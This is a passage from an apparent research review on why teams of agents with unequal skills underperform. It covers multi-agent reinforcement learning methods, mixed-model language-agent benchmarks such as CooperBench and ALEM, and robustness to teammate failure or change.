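Sunehag and colleagues introduced VDN in 2017 to prevent what they called the "lazy agent" problem. One agent learns something useful first. Its teammate's exploration then interferes and lowers the team's reward, so the teammate learns to do nothing. This can happen even when credit is assigned accurately, because an untrained teammate may hinder the team more than it helps. The team does worse because the idle agent never gets the practice that would make it useful.

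Large teams also make credit harder to assign, even if everyone has the same skills. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023), Radke, Larson and colleagues studied independently learning agents that pool their rewards and split them equally. Pooling helps in the game Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans the river, but cleaning earns nothing by itself. Each agent gets a share of the apples its teammates pick, which makes cleaning worth learning.

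As a team grows, each agent's actions have less influence on its reward relative to its teammates' actions. Suppose an action can change one agent's reward by r before pooling, and each teammate's reward varies independently with a standard deviation of r. In a team of n, the effect of the agent's action is then 1/√(n − 1) times the noise from its teammates' rewards. The two are equal in a pair, but the effect is half the noise in a team of five and a quarter of it in a team of 17. Radke and colleagues proved that the information in the team reward approaches zero as the team grows.

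Small teams did best in the experiments. In a problem with four states, a single agent earned 25% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 67%, while larger teams brought diminishing returns. In Cleanup, teams of two or four did best. With four agents, two cleaned different parts of the river while the other two picked apples. With six, three agents cleaned, and two of them mostly cleaned the same stretch of river.

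The hospital teams all had three members, so team size does not explain the differences between them. But the Cleanup result shows that agents with the same skills can also fail to divide the work well when the reward carries too little information about who contributed.

### Agents that learn at different speeds

Unequal skills can make one role easier to learn than another. Suppose agent A can finish a job alone with probability 0.6 or hand it to agent B, a specialist who succeeds with probability 0.2 at first and 1 after practice. If A learns quickly, it keeps the job, because 0.6 exceeds 0.2. B then gets to practise only when A experiments, and the team's success rate may stay at 0.6 even though it could reach 1. A forced-cooperation team avoids this trap because A cannot finish the job without B. The trap does not seem to explain why IQL did worse with the hospital's specialised team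 than with its forced-cooperation team, because a single agent in the hospital had ample time to finish the shorter task.

In *Learning Heterogeneous Agent Cooperation via Multiagent League Training* (2022), Fu, Ai and colleagues expected this problem to affect rare types of agent most. For example, a team with two aircraft and eight ground vehicles gathers much less experience of flying than of driving. The aircraft learn from noisier estimates and may fall behind, and the ground vehicles may learn to manage without them.

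Heterogeneous league training keeps up to five earlier versions of the team's policies. In 90% of training episodes, one type of agent uses an old version while the others use the current one. The agents therefore practise with both skilled and unskilled teammates, and a hypernetwork adjusts their behaviour to the teammates' level.

Fu and colleagues tested league training in simulated battles between two equal sides, each with two drones, four ground units with missiles and four with shorter-range guns. The drones could attack, repair ground units and reduce the damage they took. League training reached a win rate of 98%. A well-tuned version of QMIX reached 88%, or 92% with a specially designed description of the state. These figures are averages of the best results from four runs. Because the comparison changes the whole algorithm, we can't tell how much the old teammates contributed.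 The comparison also doesn't include a uniform team.

Fu and colleagues used the same experiment to measure how hard each role was to learn. They took the fully trained team, replaced one type's policy with an earlier version, and recorded how far the win rate fell. If an early version works nearly as well as the final one, the role is easy to learn. Replacing the drones' policy with an almost random one cut the win rate by 90 percentage points on average, more than for either ground unit. But the drones improved quickly. Once the earlier versions came from teams that won about 40% of their battles, replacing the policy of the units with guns usually caused the largest drop, and those units remained the slowest to improve.

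This result does not fit the idea that rare types fall behind, since there were twice as many gun units as drones. Differences in the roles' demands seem to have mattered more than the amount of experience. The measure is also ambiguous, because a large drop can mean either that a role is hard to learn or that the team depends heavily on it.

### Updating one agent at a time

Even agents that learn equally fast can lower the team's reward by changing their behavior at the same time. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if they choose differently, 0 if both choose 0, and −1 if both choose 1. Suppose each agent currently chooses 0 with probability 0.7, for an average reward of 0.75. With such a teammate, choosing 0 earns 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 on average, and choosing 1 earns 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. Both agents therefore switch to 1, and the reward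 drops to −1. If agent 1 switches first and agent 2 takes the change into account, agent 2 chooses 0 and the team earns 2.

HAPPO and HATRPO, two algorithms from the same paper, apply this idea to whole networks. Each agent has its own policy network, and the agents update in a random order. The method rests on splitting the team's advantage into a sum,

A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ),

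where each term is the gain from one agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it. When agent 2 updates, the algorithm gives more weight to past episodes in which agent 1 acted as its new policy would. HATRPO strictly limits how far each policy may move in one update, while HAPPO uses the simpler limit from MAPPO. Zhong and colleagues proved that the exact version of the method never lowers the team's expected reward. The proof assumes that every agent can observe the full state, and the practical algorithms only approximate the exact version.

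HAPPO succeeded most clearly on a simulated humanoid whose 17 agents controlled different body parts. Over three runs, HAPPO learned to walk, while MAPPO with a shared network learned nothing useful. On five simpler robots, HAPPO usually did slightly better. In football drills, its lead over MAPPO grew from less than 3 percentage points in the two simplest to 11 in the hardest, where HAPPO scored 88% of the time and MAPPO 77%. Zhong and colleagues attribute the growing lead to more varied roles, but the drills also became harder and involved more players.

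HAPPO differs from MAPPO in its separate networks and its order of updates, and both seem to matter. In tasks with two robotic hands, HAPPO did better even though MAPPO also used separate networks. In the tests on the walking robot, HAPPO did worse with a shared network. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) also found HAPPO with shared networks so unstable that some runs in a mixed StarCraft battle never converged.

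### Marines and Medivacs

Separate networks look less favourable in StarCraft battles. In *GHQ*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) designed battles that pit a team of Marines, which shoot, and Medivacs, which fly and heal, against a larger number of enemy Marines. Their algorithm, grouped hybrid Q-learning (GHQ), gives each unit type its own network. It combines values within each group as QMIX does, while the groups learn independently. An additional training term makes each group's behaviour more informative about the other's.

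The table shows average win rates. GHQ and the tuned version of QMIX trained for 5 million steps, over five runs. MAPPO and HAPPO trained for 10 million, over three runs. QMIX and MAPPO shared one network across both types of unit.

| Marines + Medivacs | Enemy Marines | GHQ | Tuned QMIX | MAPPO | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 2 | 15 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 6 + 2 | 16 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
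| 8 + 3 | 21 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 8 + 4 | 23 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 12 + 4 | 30 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 15 + 2 | 28 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 + 2 | 30 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GHQ beat tuned QMIX on six of the seven maps, but its lead exceeds two standard errors on only three of them. Yu and colleagues report much stronger statistical significance because they generated 500 artificial results per algorithm from the averages and spreads of the real runs.

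The learned behaviour suggests that sharing made the two types act too much alike. With QMIX, Marines and Medivacs both spent the opening moving in the same directions and then stopped to shoot or heal. With GHQ, a Medivac flew ahead to draw enemy fire away from the Marines. But when Yu and colleagues added only separate group networks to QMIX, the win rate improved on two of the new maps and stayed about the same on the map with 16 Marines and 2 Medivacs, where results also varied more between runs.

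HAPPO, which gives every agent a separate network, almost never won. On MMM2, an existing mixed map, Yu and colleagues recorded a win rate of 10% for HAPPO and 84% for MAPPO. Zhong and colleagues recorded 89% for HAPPO and 94% for MAPPO on the same map, though they trained for 20 million steps instead of 10 million. The large difference between HAPPO's two results suggests that training time and implementation can matter more than whether agents share a network.

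Yu and colleagues also trained uniform teams with tuned QMIX. Against 15 enemy Marines, a team of 11 Marines never won, 12 won half the time, and 13 always won. Six Marines with two Medivacs won 80% or 92% of the time (the paper gives both figures), so eight mixed units did better than 11 Marines. Yu and colleagues estimate that one Medivac is worth about 3.5 Marines. Mixed skills clearly let a team of a given size achieve more, although a Medivac is also much sturdier than a Marine. The win rates do not show whether the mixed team came as close to its best possible performance as the uniform teams did to theirs.

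### HeMAC and rising heterogeneity

*The Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge* (Dansereau, Lopez Yepez and colleagues, 2025) introduced HeMAC, a benchmark in which the differences between agents increase in stages. The simplest challenge has quadcopters that can reach targets and fast observer aircraft that can see far but cannot reach anything. The second adds obstacles and limits the quadcopters' batteries and the observers' communication range. The third adds ground vehicles that stay on roads, recharge the quadcopters and collect the targets.

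Dansereau and colleagues used MAPPO, QMIX and IPPO to train teams in the easiest version of each challenge for 1 million steps, with ten runs per algorithm. IPPO is an independent version of MAPPO in which each agent's critic sees only that agent's observations. For comparison, the researchers wrote simple rules for each type of agent.

IPPO and MAPPO clearly beat the rules in the simplest challenge but did little better than the rules in the harder ones. In the third, MAPPO did worse than both IPPO and the rules. QMIX did worst overall and performed poorly even in the simplest challenge. The team could have scored at least as high as the rules did, so MAPPO's lower score in the third challenge was a failure to use the team's abilities.

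Differences between the agents may not have caused the failure. The harder challenges also have more agents, obstacles and tasks, and a million steps is a short training run. Agents receive individual penalties in addition to the team reward, which changes the credit assignment problem. QMIX also had its own disadvantage, because Dansereau and colleagues had to pad the agents' observations and actions to a common size.

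A separate test found no benefit from sharing a network among agents of the same type in IPPO. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) studies how mixed teams generalise to new partners, and uses a baseline that shares networks this way, with one for all drones and another for all observers.

### Which algorithms show the drop

An experiment can show that unequal skill lowers success under a particular algorithm only if it trains uniform and unequal teams on the same task. The hospital experiment did this, and without fatigue the unequal teams succeeded less often under VDN, QMIX and IQL, while MAPPO learned too little for a useful comparison. In StarCraft, by contrast, mixed teams trained with tuned QMIX needed fewer units to win. Unequal skill therefore does not lower success under QMIX on every task.

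The papers on HAPPO, HATRPO, HetGPPO, GHQ and league training don't compare each method's results with unequal and uniform teams. They show that these methods often do better than other algorithms with unequal teams, but the methods might do better still with uniform ones. The HeMAC results don't settle whether IPPO and MAPPO do better with uniform teams either, because the tasks changed along with the agents.

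Testing whether a shared network causes the drop would take four sets of runs, with uniform and unequal teams each trained on shared and on separate networks. If sharing is the cause, separate networks should help the unequal team more than the uniform one. Zhong and colleagues' experiment with a walking robot comes closest to this test. Sharing did more harm with six agents than with two, but the teams differed in size as well as in the variety of their members.

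## Language-model teams with stronger and weaker members

Agents built on large language models are already trained when they join a team. Each one reads a written description of its situation and responds with an action or a message, usually without having practised the task with its teammates. If unequal members still do worse together, the cause must therefore be something other than poor exploration, a shared network or misplaced credit.

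An agent's skill in these teams depends largely on its model, so a mixed-model team, whose agents run on different models, usually has stronger and weaker members. But models also differ in habits, such as how they describe a location, which could cause trouble even between equally able agents. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and the scores below apply only to the models named.

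### What equal agents already lose

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, and each had to add one feature to the same program. They worked on separate copies and could send each other messages. The two features were compatible, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions changed overlapping code. A pair succeeded only if its changes could be merged and passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent added both features.

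| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Over all five models, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents. (The paper's own summaries range from 30% in the abstract to about 50% for the leading models. An appendix that averages over levels of difficulty puts the loss at 41%.)

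Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner would not write that code. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, and in 26% the agents failed to exchange the information they needed. Messages reduced clashes between edits but did not raise the success rate. All of these failures occurred between agents of equal ability.

Larger teams did even worse, with success on 46 tasks falling from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added another feature that had to work, and features succeeded independently, success would have fallen only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

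Equally skilled agents showed a similar loss in a simpler task. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents partial maps of the same 6 × 6 maze. Each map hid about half the cells, but together they showed the whole maze, and the agents had to agree on every move. The score was the fraction of the distance to the goal that the pair covered. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, even though the lone agent also had to combine two partial maps.

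If we compared a mixed-model team with a single agent, we would therefore attribute to unequal skill a loss in performance that also occurs in teams of equal agents. It is better to compare the mixed team with teams made up of copies of each of its models.

### Unequal roles in ALEM

Agents that run the same model can also differ in skill. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) presents ALEM, a survival game in which a warrior, a forager and a miner gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and descend through nine levels. The game uses what the researchers call soft specialisation. Any agent can attempt any action, but in actions that belong to a role, the specialist always succeeds and the others succeed with probability 1 − α. The difficulty parameter α is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 in the easy, medium and hard settings,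 so non-specialists succeed 70%, 40% or 10% of the time. In the hard setting, the warrior needs ten attempts on average to make a pickaxe, which the miner makes at the first attempt.

ALEM's agents form a specialised team, but they are worse than fully skilled agents at everything outside their role, whereas the hospital's specialists were at least as good as the uniform team at every treatment. The best result ALEM's team can reach may therefore be lower than a fully skilled team's.

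ALEM counts two kinds of reward separately. Base reward is for ordinary achievements, such as making a sword. Coordination reward is for achievements that involve several agents, such as two agents mining the same block at the same moment or one finishing a job another has just begun. Both are percentages of the maximum.

Tessera and colleagues trained agents with IPPO, MAPPO, a relative of VDN, and a version of IPPO that uses HyperMARL, a hypernetwork method from an earlier paper with Tessera as first author. The table gives the results of the best algorithm, the average over 13 language models, and the results of a hand-written script that had access to the full state.

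| Team | Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for 100 million steps | Coordination | 20.0 | 17.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained for 1 billion steps | Coordination | 22.0 | 19.8 | 17.6 |
| Trained for 1 billion steps | Base | 21.0 | 20.1 | 13.6 |
| Script | Coordination | 36.5 | 31.8 | 17.0 |
| Language models | Coordination | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

After 100 million steps, the trained agents' coordination reward was 14.4 points lower in the hard setting than in the easy one. After 1 billion steps, the difference was only 4.4 points, so most of it came from slower learning rather than a lower limit on what the agents could eventually achieve. Even after 3 billion steps, the best algorithm earned only 18% of the total reward in the hard setting, while a team of three of the researchers earned 22% in one session, using only 455 of the 10,000 steps allowed.

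None of these declines measures the effect of unequal skill alone, because α changes several things at once. From easy to hard, the probability that a joint task requires all three agents rises from 30% to 90%. The time window for finishing a teammate's job shrinks from 9–17 steps to 3–6. Some tasks allow a solo attempt but give a larger reward for joint action, and the chance that the solo attempt fails also rises from 30% to 90%.

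A smaller test with Gemma 4 31B added the difficulties one at a time. Base reward was 12.8% for a single agent, 11.4% for three agents without roles, 10.1% with soft specialisation, and 7.3% in the full hard setting. Soft specialisation lowered reward by 1.3 points, but the confidence intervals of neighbouring results overlap. Some of that drop could also come from reduced individual ability, since non-specialists often fail however well the team cooperates.

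The language models' average barely changed with difficulty. Tessera and colleagues suggest that most of them coordinated too poorly for α to matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, earning 17.5% of the coordination reward in the hard setting, about as much as the agents trained for a billion steps. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base reward among the language models, at 11.8%, but a coordination reward of only 4.2%. The much smaller Gemma 4 26B earned less base reward (5.9%) but more coordination reward (9.5%).

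### Mixing models in one team

In those tests, all three agents ran on the same model. Tessera and colleagues then tried six mixed-model teams in the hard setting and compared each with the average score of its three models in same-model teams. The table gives the difference in percentage points. The last two columns compare the mixed team's coordination reward with that of its weakest member's same-model team. (The first four figures for mixed teams follow from the published averages and differences.)

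| Warrior, forager, miner | Base change | Coordination change | Mixed team's coordination | Weakest same-model team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.1 | −1.3 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | +2.0 | −2.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 27B | +0.5 | −2.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B | +1.8 | −3.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
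| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | −0.1 | −6.9 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.0 | −3.3 | 8.6 | 8.8 |

On average, the mixed teams lost 3.3 points of coordination reward and gained 1.1 points of base reward. The last two rows use the same three models in different roles, so there are only five distinct combinations. Counting that combination once gives an average loss of 2.9 points and an average gain of 1.2.

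The scoring rules could produce this pattern even if the mixed teams cooperated as well as the others. A base achievement counts as soon as any agent unlocks it, so one strong member is enough. Coordination achievements usually depend on two or three agents, and one weak agent can make them fail. Unequal ability should therefore raise the base score and lower the coordination score, so a below-average coordination score does not prove that mixed teams carry a coordination burden.

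It is harder to explain in this way why a mixed team would score lower than three copies of its weakest member. Two of the five combinations did, but the team with GPT-5.4 as warrior fell short by only half a point, well within the margin of error. The clearer case is the team with Gemini 3.1 Pro as warrior and two Gemma models, which earned 5.0%, while three copies of any one of its members earned at least 8.8%.

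Rotating the roles so that Gemini became the miner raised the same team's score from 5.0% to 8.6%. Since the models were the same, the first arrangement must have left some of their ability unused. The change may have helped because the miner makes the pickaxes, which much of the later progress depends on, and the other roles rarely manage to make them in the hard setting. However, each arrangement had only ten runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

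Tessera and colleagues suggest that members of mixed teams may struggle to match each other's ways of communicating and planning. Without messages, the coordination reward of same-model teams fell from 17.5% to 5.3% for Gemini and from 8.8% to 3.8% for Gemma 4 31B. The two models also used messages differently, with 36% of Gemini's messages coordinating the timing of actions, compared with 22% of Gemma's. But no experiment tested whether such differences caused the mixed teams' losses.

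### Unequal ability or different habits

The maze experiments help separate the two explanations because they include models of nearly equal ability from different companies and models of very unequal ability from the same company. The table compares the scores of mixed pairs with the scores the same models reached when paired with copies of themselves. Each mixed pair has two scores because the order in which the agents speak also matters.

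| Stronger and weaker model | Each with its own copy | Average of the two | Stronger starts | Weaker starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88, 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 0.76, 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.55, 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.39, 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
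| Grok 3 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90, 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The first two pairs and the last one are very unequal, but all three beat the average when the stronger model started and roughly matched or beat it when the weaker one started. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are almost equally good with their own copies but did worse together whichever started, so unequal ability cannot explain that loss. The margins of error for this pair are 0.07 and 0.09, so the loss is clearer when GPT-4.1 mini starts.

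Teaming models from different companies does not always hurt performance. Grok 3 mini did as well with Claude Sonnet 4 as with a copy of itself, provided Grok started. Davidson and colleagues observed that Grok challenged wrong moves where other models gave in. In ALEM, the all-Gemma team lost the least coordination reward. This fits the idea that related models work together more easily, but it was the only team drawn from a single model family.

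The transcripts suggest how agents' different habits cause trouble. If one agent writes a cell as (row, column) and the other reads it as (column, row), they will disagree about where the walls are. When o3 started, it described its whole map, numbered the rows and columns, and asked for the missing cells. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini started, it only proposed a move to the right. o3 partly adapted to this style and planned only a step or two ahead, so it did not use all of its ability.

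Davidson and colleagues tested the importance of the opening by letting o3 write only the first message and then replacing it with GPT-4.1 mini. The two copies of GPT-4.1 mini then did substantially better than they did without o3's message. The message mainly gave them a common way to describe the maze. It could not have given them the route, because o3 had seen only half the maze. When o3 joined later, it helped less the longer the weaker models had already talked.

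### When the others know who the expert is

A strong member helps a team only if the others use what it knows. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of four agents that discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In two tasks, the agents ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. In a third, they ranked candidates in a student election. One agent received all the expert information.

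Some groups consisted entirely of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, some entirely of GPT-4o mini agents, and some had two of each. In the single-model groups, the agents differed only in the information they had. The score is the sum of the distances between each item's place in the ranking and its correct place, so lower is better.

| Task | Expert alone | Four experts | One expert, identified to the team |
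|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.4 |
| Sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 30.6 |
| Student election | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

A team that knows who the expert is can do at least as well as the expert alone by copying the expert's ranking. The additional error is therefore a failure to use ability that the team has. Four experts together did about as well as one expert alone, so the discussion itself did not cause the error, though the four-expert results come from only three runs of each kind of group.

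Telling the team who the expert was hardly changed the results in the Moon and sea tasks, even though the instructions told the others to start from the expert's ranking and avoid compromises. It helped more in the student election, where the error had been 6.1. When each agent in the election task knew about a different candidate, telling the team who knew what reduced the amount by which its error exceeded the best individual's from 66% to 17%.

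Pappu and colleagues used another language model to classify what the agents did in the discussions. In one example, the expert explained why a heater was of little use on the Moon, and another agent proposed a compromise position for it. Groups that compromised more fell further short of their expert's performance, with correlations of 0.55 in the Moon task and 0.69 in the student election. Groups whose other members deferred to the expert more had smaller shortfalls (−0.44 and −0.68). The sea task showed the same tendencies, but they were not statistically significant. These correlations do not prove that compromise caused the errors. The voting rule may also have contributed, since it gave the expert one vote in four.

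The loss grew as teams expanded from two agents to four and then eight. But the tendency to average opinions may also protect a team, since one agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage in groups without an expert.

Pappu and colleagues also report losses of 6.3% to 41.1% on standard test questions, measured against an ideal team that gives the right answer whenever at least one member has it. The paper's results show that these losses came from teams that did not know who the expert was, although its abstract and conclusion attribute them to teams that did. Each test had its own team of four OpenAI and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

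| Test | Best single model | Team, expert not identified | Team, expert identified | Ideal team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

When the teams were told which member was the expert, the shortfall was between 3.7% and 24.2%, and the teams beat their best single model on four of the five tests. The comparison with the best single model favours the teams, because the researchers chose the expert for each question by checking which model did best on it, and no single model had this information.

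Without this help, the teams stayed within two points of their best model on four tests, a difference too small to mean much with 100 questions per test. The larger loss was on MATH-500, where GPT-4o mini scored 73.5% alone but had two teammates that scored below 40%. Weaker members can evidently hold back a stronger one on ordinary questions, but the ranking tasks provide the clearest evidence.

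### One weak member in a chain of five

Agents that work in sequence have to build on a weak member's work, which agents in a discussion can ignore. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a software team of a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester, who worked mostly in that order. The team's only task was to program the game Snake, and the researchers checked how many of six functions worked. They replaced members that ran on Qwen Plus with weaker ones that ran on Qwen1.5 32B, and ran each arrangement about ten times.

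A weak engineer reduced the completion rate to zero, while a weak member in any other role lowered it by less. Unusually, a team with a weak tester produced more lines of code for the same amount of text processed, and at lower cost. The weak tester found fewer faults, so the engineer spent less time fixing them. A team can therefore look more efficient because it does less of the necessary work.

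Xu and colleagues then introduced weak members one after another, beginning with the product manager. The members' effects roughly multiplied, as in tasks where every step must succeed, so several weak members together usually did more damage than the weakest member alone.

There is little evidence for this rule on the completion rate, because only the teams with two and three weak members test it. With a single weak member, the rule is true by definition, and once the engineer is weak, both the prediction and the result are zero. The pattern could also arise without poor coordination, since errors at successive steps would multiply even if the members worked together perfectly.

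### Letting a judge choose

A weaker member might even be useful if the team can discard its bad work. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, describe when this should pay. Let M be the average quality of the agents' answers, O the average quality of the best answer in each set, and s the skill of whoever chooses, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. The expected quality of the chosen answer is then

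Q = s·O + (1 − s)·M.

If the best model alone has quality μ, a mixed team beats it when s exceeds (μ − M)/(O − M). With invented values of μ = 0.8, M = 0.7 and O = 0.9, the threshold is 0.5. A weaker member that lowers M to 0.6 without raising O increases the threshold to 0.67. Such a member is worth having only if it sometimes gives the best answer and the judge can recognise that answer.

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested teams of three on 42 tasks, including coding, ethics and creative writing. The agents answered separately, and one of three methods then produced the team's answer: a panel of three other models chose one, the agents voted, or another model blended the answers. The table shows how often the team's answer beat a single answer from Claude Opus, with ties counting as half. The panel that chose answers also first judged all the results, and the last column gives the verdict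 of two independent judges.

| Team | Method | First panel | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Panel chooses | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 | Panel chooses | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Claude Opus | Panel chooses | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 | Agents vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 | Answers blended | 0.179 | 0.312 |

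The team with Claude Haiku, a much weaker and cheaper model, did best. This result is exploratory, because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. Haiku also replaced GPT-5.4 rather than being added to the team, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with Haiku's weakness. The replacement put two Anthropic models in the team, and one of the three judges on the first panel was Claude Sonnet, also from Anthropic. Under DeepSeek, the one judge on that panel unrelated to any of the agents, the two teams had similar win rates of 0.631 and 0.595.

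The planned comparisons more firmly support the broader point that using different models can be an advantage. When a panel chose among the answers, three different strong models clearly beat three copies of one model. The same three models lost that advantage when they voted, and did worst when another model blended their answers. Compromise was also associated with worse results in the ranking tasks. But these agents never had to work together. None of them built on a teammate's answer before the panel chose, so a weak member could not mislead a stronger one or spoil a joint action.

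## Policies that survive a change of teammate

Most of the experiments described so far tested agents with the teammates they had trained with. In practice, robots break down and new partners join. Such changes should be harder on a team whose members cannot replace one another. When an agent fails, the others have to do its work. When a partner behaves in a new way, the team still has the same skills, but the others have to adapt to unfamiliar actions. When a partner has new skills, the best division of work may change. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately, and a method that solves one may not solve the others.

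### When an agent fails

Suppose three agents have to complete a task with three steps, and each agent independently fails with probability 0.1 before the work starts. If every agent can do every step, the team fails only when all three agents fail, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. If each agent can do only one step, and each has a different step, any one failure stops the team, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

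Most of this risk disappears if each agent learns one more step. If agent A can do steps 1 and 2, agent B steps 2 and 3, and agent C steps 3 and 1, then two agents can do each step, and the team is stuck only if at least two agents fail. The probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, about a tenth of the earlier figure. Teaching every agent the remaining step would lower the risk by only another 2.7 percentage points, so a team can be fairly robust even if its members are not interchangeable.

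In larger teams, it also matters who covers for whom. With ten agents and ten steps, the team gets stuck 65% of the time if only one agent knows each step. If the agents form a ring and each also learns its neighbour's step, this falls to 8.8%. If they instead form five pairs and the members of each pair learn each other's step, it falls to 4.9%, because only five combinations of two failures can stop the team, compared with ten in the ring.

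All these figures assume that agents fail independently. A power cut or a fault in a shared network could disable the whole team at once. Suppose such a shared failure has probability 0.02, while each agent's total chance of failing stays at 0.1.

| Agents able to do each step | Stuck, independent failures | Stuck, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.271 | 0.241 |
| Two | 0.028 | 0.039 |
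| All three | 0.001 | 0.021 |

The shared cause of failure makes the fully flexible team about 20 times as likely to get stuck. It slightly helps the team with only one holder of each skill, because a single failure already leaves that team stuck and simultaneous failures do no further harm.

The calculation covers only what the surviving agents can do. In the storeroom, a robot that has always gone left is capable of fetching the parcel on the right, but it may never have learned to. Overlapping skills help only if the survivors notice the failure and their policies include a response to it.

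### When a partner behaves in a new way

A newcomer with the same skills but a different convention can ruin a team's performance, as in the storeroom when both robots go left. Researchers test for this by pairing agents from separate training runs (cross-play) and comparing the result with self-play, in which agents work with the partners or copies they trained with. Zero-shot coordination means working well with an unfamiliar partner without any practice together.

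Much of this research uses Overcooked, where the two cooks have equal skills. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but much worse with a "proxy human", a model that imitates human players.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced a popular remedy, fictitious co-play (FCP), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 policies. The saved policies no longer changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them. The table shows how many dishes it delivered per episode with partners it had never met, and how this changed when its training partners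 were less varied.

| Unfamiliar partner | Trained with all checkpoints | Final checkpoints only | Final checkpoints, varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Including the earlier checkpoints made the largest difference, especially with untrained partners, although the FCP agent had trained with other untrained agents. FCP also scored higher than the rival methods in games with 114 people, and leaving out the earlier checkpoints again reduced its score.

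Strouse and colleagues describe the checkpoints as partners of different skill levels. But an untrained cook can take every action a trained one can and differs only in its policy. FCP therefore prepares an agent for partners that behave in new ways, including incompetently, but not for a partner that is unable to do part of the job.

Later work has qualified the idea that a varied set of partners matters most. Partners from different training runs, for example, may not vary much. *PopGen* (2026) found that the partners FCP generated in its version of Overcooked mostly fetched onions. Agents trained by self-play or FCP received no reward with their worst partners, a failure that an average over all partners can hide. More diverse partners raised both the worst-case and the average reward, but the average levelled off once the training pool had about four members.

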